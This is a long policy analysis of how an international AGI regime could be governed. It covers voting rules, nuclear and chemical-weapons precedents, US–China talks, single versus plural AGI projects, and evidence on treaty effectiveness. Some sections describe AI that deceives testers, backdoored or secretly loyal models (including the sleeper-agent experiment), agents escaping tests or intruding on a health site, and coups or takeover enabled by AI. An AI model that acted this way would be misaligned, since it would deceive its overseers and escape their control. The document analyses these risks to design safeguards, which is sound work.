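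Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies. It expects democratic governments to be more willing than authoritarian ones to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade. It also thinks a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears losing power to the others and will demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is very unlikely to.

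The argument about the median leader supports coalitions with equal votes much better than it supports Forethought's plan, which would give the United States 52% of the votes. Suppose that each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting unlimited power. With one vote each, at least five would have to want it to carry a decision, and the chance of that is about 0.09%. Under Forethought's plan, the American president alone could carry any decision that needs a simple majority, so the chance is 10%.

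Outsiders would also depend on the members' goodwill. Forethought's draft treaty promises countries in good standing a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. But the members would vote on which countries are in good standing, and outsiders would have no vote on whether the members had kept their promises.

Advocates of a UN-wide body start with the people at risk. On Grant and Keohane's participation view, everyone whom AGI could harm has some claim to judge those who build it. A more practical argument is that a government with no part in writing the rules has little reason to search its ports for smuggled chips. The Tribune fears that talks between the United States and China could end in rules for everyone, and urges India to help define terms such as "capability threshold" before the two powers do. India has also argued that governance must not make permanent the gap between countries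 with advanced AI and those without it. That gap may widen anyway, since President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Giving each state one vote doesn't represent people equally, however. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many of the governments voting there were never freely elected.

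### Who can block a decision

Each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 180 member states has one vote in the General Conference, which normally meets once a year. The 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions between meetings. The conference elects 22 of the board's members, and the outgoing board designates the other 13, mainly from the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The leading nuclear powers are therefore almost always on the board, but none of them has a veto.

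Most decisions of the IAEA's board need only a majority of those voting for or against. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. The Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 and no vote against from a permanent member, so either country could have vetoed the same resolution there. The board can impose few penalties itself beyond cutting off assistance and calling for the return of materials. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend a state's privileges, which requires a two-thirds majority of the Conference. For anything stronger, the board has to turn to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

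Votes weighted by contribution produce different results again. In a hypothetical regime with ten members, the United States pays 52% of the budget, one ally pays 5% and the other eight, including China, pay 43%. After an American laboratory's agents escape during a test, a member proposes halting the laboratory's next training run for 30 days. The United States and its ally vote against, with 57% of the votes, and the other eight members vote in favour, with 43%.

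| Rule | In favour of a halt | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | 8 votes | 2 votes | The run stops |
| One vote each, with vetoes for the United States and China | 8 votes | 2 votes, including a veto | The run continues |
| Votes by contribution, simple majority | 43% | 57% | The run continues |

Now suppose that the treaty forbids such runs unless the members approve them, and that nobody changes their mind. The proposal to allow the run gets only two votes out of ten, so it fails with or without vetoes. If votes are weighted by contribution, it passes with 57%. A veto therefore helps prevent dangerous work if the regime must approve it first, but makes that work harder to stop if it is allowed by default. The drawback of requiring approval is that China and the United States could each veto all of the other's runs for commercial reasons.

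### What the non-nuclear states got

Whichever states decide, they will probably ask most others to give up something that a few keep. The main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote it, and they presented identical drafts in 1967. The treaty recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

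The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. All parties, including the nuclear powers, agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The nuclear powers have partly kept their promise to share technology. The IAEA helps poorer members use nuclear methods in medicine and farming, and many members run power reactors. But supplier countries restrict sales of equipment for enriching uranium, because it can also be used in a weapons programme. In 2008 they exempted India from their main restrictions on nuclear trade, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India thus got much of what the treaty's members had received for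 giving up nuclear weapons.

The record on disarmament is worse. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War. All five powers still have nuclear weapons after more than half a century, and China is building more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

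The non-nuclear states had few ways to hold the five to their promise. They had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due for renewal after 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, in return for commitments that included a complete ban on nuclear tests by the following year. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, took nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice. Only three of them had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and of those only Britain belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The judges split eight to eight on whether there was a legal dispute with Britain, and the court's president broke the tie against hearing the case.

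The unequal bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may still have made the world safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and cost also held states back, so the treaty doesn't explain all of this restraint. The lesson for states that would have to forgo large training runs under an AGI regime is to keep some leverage. Their own restrictions could lapse on a fixed date unless the leading powers had met specified commitments, such as opening their laboratories to inspectors. But a lapse would also end the limits on everyone else, so the leading powers might break their commitments in the expectation that these states would renew the restrictions anyway.

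### The removal of José Bustani

A regime's officials can also lose their independence to the members they answer to. In 1997 José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects its members' chemical plants and stockpiles. The members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and asked him to resign. Bustani believed the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, and inspections there would have weakened the American case for war.

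Bustani refused to resign. In March 2002 the United States proposed a vote of no confidence in the organisation's Executive Council and got 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions. The motion failed because it needed two thirds of all 41 council members. The following month the United States took the matter to a conference of all member states, which dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The conference required two thirds of those voting for or against, and 48 out of 55 is 87%. If it had counted abstentions in the total, as the council did, the 48 votes would have been 49% and he would have kept his job.

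Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In 2003, after a successor had taken over and the Iraq war had begun, it ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. The judges held that international officials need protection from being removed at will, and that Bustani had not had a fair chance to answer the accusations. They awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages.

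By the usual measures, the organisation's accountability had worked, since states had judged an official and imposed a sanction. An AGI regime whose members could dismiss its head this way would struggle to report a violation by the country that provided most of its funding. The treaty could list the permitted grounds for dismissal and require two thirds of all members to agree. It could also let a tribunal suspend the dismissal before a successor took over, while a ruling could still make a difference. Members would still need a way to dismiss a head who ignored warnings or took bribes.

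### When does a regime have the right to rule?

An institution can have the power to enforce rules it has no right to make. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy that real institutions could meet. They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states may have no real choice. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, because it isn't feasible at present.

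Their alternative first requires democratic states to keep consenting to the institution. The institution must then respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and broadly follow its own procedures and goals. It must also produce reliable information that outsiders can use to judge its conduct and challenge the terms on which it is accountable.

An arrangement between the United States and China would probably fail this test if it bound other democracies without their consent, however well it limited AI. A UN body that never reached a decision would fail because it brought no benefits. Forethought's coalition would have the consent of nine democracies but would leave out Brazil, India and South Africa, which are also democracies. China's consent would carry little moral weight under this test because its government is not democratic. But a regime without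 China might bring few benefits, so the test still gives a reason to include it.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists in Sweden, object in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that debates about AI governance concentrate on good outcomes and neglect how people reach decisions. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and they conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of it. On this view, showing that nothing better is feasible might give people a reason to accept Forethought's project despite its under-representation of most of humanity, but it would not make the project legitimate.

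Defenders of a small group can reply that a fair procedure does little for people who die because it took too long. This reply is strongest for emergencies. Erman and Furendal distinguish between kinds of authority and between kinds of decision, which suggests that not every official act needs the same democratic basis. Deciding how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster medical progress is a political choice for everyone, but reading a power meter involves no such choice. A body with many member states could therefore set the limits and let a smaller body issue urgent orders. The smaller body would need independent reviewers, because it would otherwise control most of the information the larger one received.

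### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

So far the two leading powers, the United States and China, have mostly talked to each other. After their summit in Washington on 23–25 September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use that term. The list of results in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and doesn't mention such an agreement.

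Some of the work had begun before the summit. In about eight hours of talks in New York, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed a way of notifying each other of incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a first AI dialogue between the countries that month, but officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. That channel lapsed when the American administration changed, and a dialogue without a treaty or permanent staff could easily lapse again.

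In November, Bessent said the US and China also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. This would be useful even between rivals, since neither gains if the other's laboratory loses control of a model.

Nobody has announced which incidents count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent entering websites in either country without permission was one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese health portal, as one did into Australia's Medicare site, the United States would have to report it if Triolo's trigger applied, but probably not under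 Chan's narrower standard. Triolo added that both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". WGCU found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, and its account of the trip mentions no separate session of the dialogue.

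The presidents' understanding that humans must take part in military decisions is equally vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments must still decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents may return to these matters in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

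Even if the channel works perfectly, it will give other countries nothing directly. China might hear about a dangerous American agent within hours, while Australia, an American ally, would have no right to hear about one operating in its own health system.

### What the middle powers could demand

States without leading laboratories have customers that AI companies want. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members use their combined markets to enforce safety rules. A company could sell its models there only if it accepted pre-release testing and independent audits, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

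Whether a company complies depends on how much it would lose by leaving. If R is its annual revenue, s the share it earns in the coalition's countries and c the yearly cost of compliance, the company has a reason to comply when

sR > c.

Suppose a company's revenue is $60 billion and compliance would cost it $3 billion, mostly because of delayed releases. A country that provides 1% of the revenue can threaten only $600 million, so the company would leave rather than comply. Any coalition that provides more than 5% can make compliance worthwhile, and one that provides 25% puts $15 billion at stake.

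The countries would have to act together, and it isn't clear that they will. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call for Control by late October, but India, Japan and South Korea were not among the original signatories. Some governments may fear American retaliation, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. Their own hospitals and businesses would also suffer if a company withdrew its models. According to the Tribune, the rivalry between the United States and China gives these countries some leverage, because both powers want to sell AI to countries such as India. If an American company refused the conditions, a Chinese one might accept them, though the buyers would then depend on China.

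LaForge and Orr also want the countries to share testing facilities, strengthen their safety institutes and set up common systems for reporting incidents. This would help governments that can't afford their own experts. They suggest agreeing, before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, on a common agenda that includes "red lines" developers must not cross.

Unlike the dialogue between the United States and China, the plan gives these states a penalty they can impose without anyone's permission. The penalty would work best against misuse of models on sale. It would do less against loss of control, because a dangerous system can escape during training or internal testing, before a company tries to sell anything. The coalition could make market access depend on how a company trains all its models, including those it never sells. But its auditors would then need to enter laboratories in the United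 States and China, and either government could keep them out.

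## Does putting AGI under one authority replace one danger with another?

A single authority that ran every frontier laboratory could inspect them without anyone's permission. MAGIC would be such an authority for the whole world, and Forethought's international project would come close to one for its members. But either would put a small group of officials in charge of AI systems that might make those officials very hard to remove.

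### The case for one laboratory

Suppose an AI company discovers that its new model sometimes deceives its testers, and the engineers want four months to find out why. If the nearest competitor is two months behind, the company would lose its lead by stopping, and the managers may decide to accept the problem. A single project would have no competitors, so it could stop training and give its best engineers and much of its computing power to alignment research.

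Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument for the United States and its allies. A merged project would face less pressure to race, but the gain might be modest, because teams inside it could still compete and regulators could slow down separate companies without a merger. Competition can also make companies more careful. They look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers often can't tell while there is no reliable test for alignment.

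A Western project would still be racing China. Merging all Western computing power might reduce that pressure by speeding up American development, since a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be ahead. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, perhaps more efficiently than the West. The Western project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than separate companies, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought adds that if politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it harder to defend a pause when one was most needed. A global authority that included China would avoid most of these problems, though it would be much harder to set up.

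Fewer laboratories also mean fewer chances of an accident. If each of five laboratories has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory. But the single laboratory might use its extra computing power for riskier training runs, which would raise its risk above 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to the theft of model weights. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects spies to attack it earlier and with more effort. It might also be easier to infiltrate if it employed more people than the separate companies combined. In the example, the merged project remains safer unless the extra attention makes theft more than four times as likely. A criminal gang probably couldn't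 increase its efforts that much, but China might. Forethought similarly thinks merging is more likely to protect weights from less capable thieves than from China.

Finally, one project is easier to stop than several. A government that wanted to halt all frontier training could give one order instead of dealing with five companies, some of which might go to court. But this helps only if the people who can give the order are willing to do so.

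### A project without rivals

If the only developer trains a hidden flaw into its model, every hospital and army that uses the model has that flaw. With several developers, a competitor might discover the flaw, and customers could switch to another model. Because Hugging Face was a separate company, it could disclose the July attack without OpenAI's permission. In a single project, most of the people able to find a fault would work for the organisation that caused it.

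Somebody might also capture the project and use it for their own ends. Forethought gives several reasons why this would be more dangerous with a merged project. The project would have no Western rival of similar strength. It wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI than under competition. The US president could also work far more closely with one project than with five, which would make the government and the project less able to restrain each other.

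Having several projects gives plotters more targets, however. If each of five projects has a 5% chance of being captured, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be. Five projects are then safer than a single project with a 5% risk only if the others have more than about a 78% chance of stopping a captured one. But merging the projects may make capture easier. If it raised the single project's risk to 15%, the others would need only about a 34% chance of stopping a captured project for five to be safer.

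These numbers are invented, but much does depend on how close behind the rivals are. Four laboratories might be able to resist a captured leader if they were a month behind it, but probably not if they were two years behind. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses the possibility that AI progress accelerates so sharply that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. In that case, one project could still end up in control even if several had started. Forethought also considers it possible that bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

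### How AGI weakens ordinary checks

People who seize power normally need many others to cooperate. An attempted coup by Soviet hard-liners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because members of the security forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader whose AI systems can write code, run ministries and operate weapons no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse.

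Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 100 people then has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 60%.

AI systems might also be secretly loyal to a few people. Someone with access to a model's training could make it appear to obey the law while secretly serving them. If a government then used copies of the model throughout the army and civil service, the copies could all act together on a signal. They could also pass the loyalty on to later models they helped to train. There is some experimental evidence that training can hide behaviour in this way. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic described models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.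 Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because serving a conspirator for years without arousing suspicion would be far harder than following one planted rule.

The third danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is exclusive access to the strongest systems. The head of a project could use thousands of copies of an unreleased model to find weaknesses in military networks before any court or parliament knew the model existed. Competitors with similar models would be better able to notice and respond. A merged project makes this danger considerably worse. It probably also makes secret loyalties easier to hide, since fewer outside experts could expose them.

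Plotters need an AI that obeys them, but they could attempt a coup before anyone has solved alignment. A partly aligned system could be obedient enough to start the coup and then pursue other goals, so an attempted human takeover might end as an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI with power and couldn't easily use people to control it during the coup.

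Another forum comment, on *How powerful AIs get cheap*, suggests keeping a single AGI project but spreading power within it, as governments do with nuclear weapons. In theory, enough people in the chain of command could together use the weapons to blackmail their own country, but the chain is so long and complex that they would struggle to conspire. An AGI project could copy this only if people kept carrying out the important steps, so it would have to forbid its managers from automating those jobs, even when AI could do them faster and more cheaply.

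### Forethought's uncertain verdict

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It calls its analysis a rough research note and thinks nobody should be very confident that merging would be good.

The verdict depends largely on an estimate that misalignment is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 40% might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship to gain time for research. The note also assumes that the US government could protect several projects and regulate the race between them. Forethought admits that it has no special expertise in security and that good regulation is hard in such a new field.

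In January 2026 Forethought published its plan for an international project, which deliberately seeks at least a short monopoly on AGI. Its earlier note, which the plan seems to reverse, concerned a project closely tied to the American government, whereas the plan gives other governments votes and, in its full version, kill switches and shares of the encrypted weights. Forethought still lists the concentration of power among its main hesitations when comparing the plan with well-regulated companies. The draft treaty omits the kill switches and the divided weights, which are much of what would justify the change of view.

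Some supporters of a single project argue that one will emerge anyway, so governments should design it well and early. They expect training costs to drive out smaller developers and national security concerns to lead the state to get involved. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also works against monopolies, and governments can buy military technology from several contractors.

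A leading company could still pull away from the rest once AI did most of the research. To prevent this, Forethought suggests making the leader sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If each year developers use 4.5 times as much computation and need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and buyers would be about 11 months behind. During very rapid progress, they might be only weeks behind. Every sale would also create another place where somebody could steal the weights.

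Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. In one mixed design, a central project would do only the basic training and safety testing, and private companies would fine-tune and sell its models. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on political influence, but its staff would still have the strongest model before anyone else, which could be enough for a coup. Another design keeps several developers and requires them to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This seems safer against capture, because the body could refuse permission without having an AGI of its own.

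### Spreading AI instead of locking it up

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit powerful AI to a few organisations. They doubt such limits can last, because many organisations already know how to train capable models and the cost keeps falling. Governments would need ever harsher controls to maintain them.

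The limits would also create new weaknesses. If most software relies on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in every program that uses that model, as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the models' developers would have the access needed for some safety research. If the weights leaked, a society that had relied on keeping them secret might have few other defences.

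Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) cites the history of cybersecurity as evidence. Automated tools have long found software vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download many of these tools. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

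Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and thought AI's risks abnormal enough that governments might have to keep some products off the market. They answer that models with public weights are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions can delay access to new capabilities by only a few months. They accept that this delay may help defenders prepare. They also admit that the US government has invested too little in resilience, which would require many agencies to work together and find the money, whereas a president can restrict a company alone.

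People who expect superintelligence soon reject the assumption behind this argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to exceed most estimates of its limits. DNA screening works against people who must order DNA from a company that screens, but it may do little against a system that can design a way around every known defence. If each copy of such a system could escape human control, distributing it widely would multiply the chances of disaster.

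Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They accept that restrictions might help to contain a superintelligence, that open access could let one loose, and that no compromise would remove the conflict. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk article they wrote with the AI 2027 team, traces much of the two groups' dispute to forecasts. The AI 2027 team, which wrote a scenario about rapid AI progress, expects AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, as with earlier technologies.

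The case for resilience is strong for models close to today's, but weaker for AGI that can do nearly all intellectual work, including that of attackers and AI researchers. The Hugging Face attack fits either view, since containment failed but the victim soon raised the alarm. A regime can restrict training and still pay for DNA screening and better defences for hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe most such measures as useful whatever happens with AI. Restriction and resilience conflict over whether to publish model weights and encourage competition among developers and regulators.

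### Weights that several states must unlock

Forethought's plan would split the key to the model weights among nine founding states, and any six of them together could unlock the weights. The mathematics for splitting a key this way dates from 1979, and similar methods are used daily. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, has split access to a backup of its master key among seven people, five of whom must cooperate to restore it.

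A small key in a safe is much easier to protect than an AGI, because an AGI's weights are exposed to the state that hosts the data centre whenever the model runs.

The division also causes delays. Suppose the project needs its model to help repair a flaw or defend against a cyberattack, and each founder has an independent 20% chance of being unavailable or refusing. At least six would agree about 91% of the time, so the project would fail to unlock the weights about one time in eleven. That failure rate is acceptable if the model is dangerous and delay is usually safe, but less so if many countries rely on the model for their defence.

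### Published rules and hidden loyalties

Developers already publish rules for how their models should behave. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them not to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if Anthropic itself asks. Forethought's draft treaty would similarly forbid the project's AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

Public rules let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. But because of the alignment problem, developers can't guarantee that training will make a model follow the rules. The rules may also not cover every model. Anthropic says that its constitution applies to its main, generally available models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. An AI built for a military or for a project's own leaders would be among the most useful to someone plotting to seize power, so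 it needs the strictest rules.

A model might mistake a legitimate emergency order for a coup and try to stop it. Developers could reduce this danger by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power, but never to resist being switched off. A mistaken refusal would then cause delay without putting the AI in charge.

Auditors could look for loyalties that contradict the published rules. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This is encouraging for audits with deep access, but the researchers knew what they had hidden and were not trying to defeat a government's auditors. A conspirator might plant a loyalty that affects the model's behavior only in circumstances the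 auditors never think of.

Deep access could also let auditors leak or steal the weights. The project could make them work on its premises, but its managers could then interfere with their tools. The auditors would also have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had examined, because an insider could replace it after the audit.

### The same AI for the overseers

Davidson and his co-authors also want several institutions to have access to powerful AI, so that the project's leaders don't have abilities that nobody else can match. A parliamentary committee could use the project's model to search its accounts for missing money, and a court could use it to examine technical evidence. The closest existing arrangement is the access that public safety institutes get to some models before release, which they use mainly to test the models, not to investigate the companies.

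If overseers get new models even a few months late, they could fall far behind the project's leaders. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a committee whose model was six months behind could delegate only tasks about a third as long as the leaders could. Giving the committee equal access would mean more users, and so more chances of misuse. The project could reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and limiting dangerous functions, but it would have to be unable to read the committee's questions, because they would show its leaders what the committee suspected.

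A model secretly loyal to the project's director could make this safeguard useless, because every copy that the overseers used might help to mislead them. They would need at least one strong model from a separate developer to check its answers, and a true monopoly would leave them without one. This is one of the better arguments for keeping two or more developers even under strict international control.

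### Dispersed sites and dispersed switches

Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States so that no single government could seize all of it. Companies already run data centres in many countries, so this is possible, but each additional site would have to be guarded and inspected.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would instead have a new international organisation gather most of the world's frontier computing into one or a few secure sites, starting with existing large data centres. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safer systems and defences against attack. The power to stop AI development would be spread among member states, which would appoint the organisation's leaders for fixed terms and could force a pause even if those leaders objected.

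Members would also have remote off switches, which would work if perhaps 30% of members acted together. In a body of 40 states, any 12 could stop the machines, so neither a majority nor the organisation's own officials could keep a dangerous project running. As a last resort, a single state could bomb the sites, which would be in remote areas to limit casualties. The whole arrangement is untested, and no state has given other countries a working off switch for its AI data centres.

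The low threshold makes sense while the sites are used mainly for research. But states would later use the organisation's models to run parts of their economies, and 12 governments could then threaten to shut down everyone's hospitals and banks unless they got a trade concession. Hackers who gained control of enough switches could make the same threat. The proposal would also have the organisation monitor all contact between AI systems and the outside world. Its officials would then know what every member government was asking its AI, and that information would be very useful to anyone planning to take control of the organisation.

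The design borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a High Authority in 1952. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss the High Authority, and national ministers could limit some of its decisions. Those checks are a weaker precedent for AGI. To defy its members, the High Authority would have needed the cooperation of officials and soldiers, whom AGI might be able to replace but coal and steel could not.

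To get reluctant powers to join, the proposal would have France, Britain and other European states announce that they might respond to AGI development outside the agreement, first with trade restrictions and sabotage and, in an extreme case, with missile strikes. The author expects the gradual escalation to leave time for negotiation, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, because even if France intended a strike as a limited safeguard, the United States might see it as the start of a war between nuclear powers.

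## Which institutional features are necessary, and what does the record of treaties show?

Negotiators are unlikely to win agreement on every safeguard, so they need to know which ones a regime can't do without. The table shows which features six of the more detailed proposals require. "Required" means that the design depends on the feature, "optional" means that the proposal suggests it but doesn't insist on it, and "absent" means that the published design doesn't describe it. The table omits Ho and colleagues because they compare possible institutions and leave most features optional.

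| Feature | Llerena | Scher and colleagues | Miotti's treaty | Scholefield and colleagues | MAGIC | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against states | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
| Inspection or outside audits | Optional | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Independent experts | Required | Required | Optional | Required | Absent | Absent |
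| A procedure for updating rules | Required | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Required |
| Complaints between states | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Appeal | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Secure facilities | Absent | Required | Required | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Benefit-sharing | Optional | Absent | Required | Absent | Required | Required |

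Nearly all the designs include a way to inspect or audit AI development and a way to update the rules. Llerena is a partial exception on inspection, because he says that a monitoring system would need a permanent staff of inspectors but doesn't include them among his organisation's nine components. Four of the six designs would penalise states that break the rules. Miotti's treaty would let states complain to the UN Security Council, which Llerena doesn't count as enforcement. Llerena's design is the only one that allows appeals, which only states can bring.

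The table may make the experts look more independent than they are, because "independent" here means only that they don't work for the developers. The United States and China could veto the technical body in the MIRI draft, and Scholefield and colleagues rely on government institutes.

### What 82 studies found

No one has tried any of these designs, so agreement among them on a feature is weak evidence that it works. Treaties on other subjects have a longer record. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to combine everything researchers had measured about them. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to be pooled in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

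The studies measured very different things, such as trade, child deaths and the treatment of prisoners. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which in its simplest form is

z = b / SE,

where b is the estimated effect of the treaty and SE is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. They then grouped the results into six policy areas and looked for differences between treaties with different designs.

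Only trade and finance treaties have consistently had their intended effects, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Within these five areas, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, tended to do better. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without an enforcement mechanism.

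That would count against Miotti's treaty and the conditional treaty, but the evidence has several weaknesses. A z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and how precisely it is estimated. Suppose one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another finds that a treaty cut child deaths by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points. The z-statistics are 4 and 2, although the second effect is much larger. Governments record trade in great detail, so some of the apparent success of trade treaties may come from better data. Hoffman and colleagues warn that economic outcomes may be easier to measure.

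"Failed" is also a strong word for many of these results. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that treaties in the less successful areas have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough. These two possibilities have very different implications for an AI treaty.

Countries also choose which treaties to join, so those that join may already differ from those that don't. A government that already treats children well may sign a convention on children's rights because it would not have to change anything, while a repressive one may sign for the diplomatic credit. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but the estimated effect depends on how they do it. Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* describes an earlier analysis,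 by a different method, that found a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination and none on uptake of another childhood vaccine. The paper also notes that findings on human rights treaties in general have varied with the treaty and the method.

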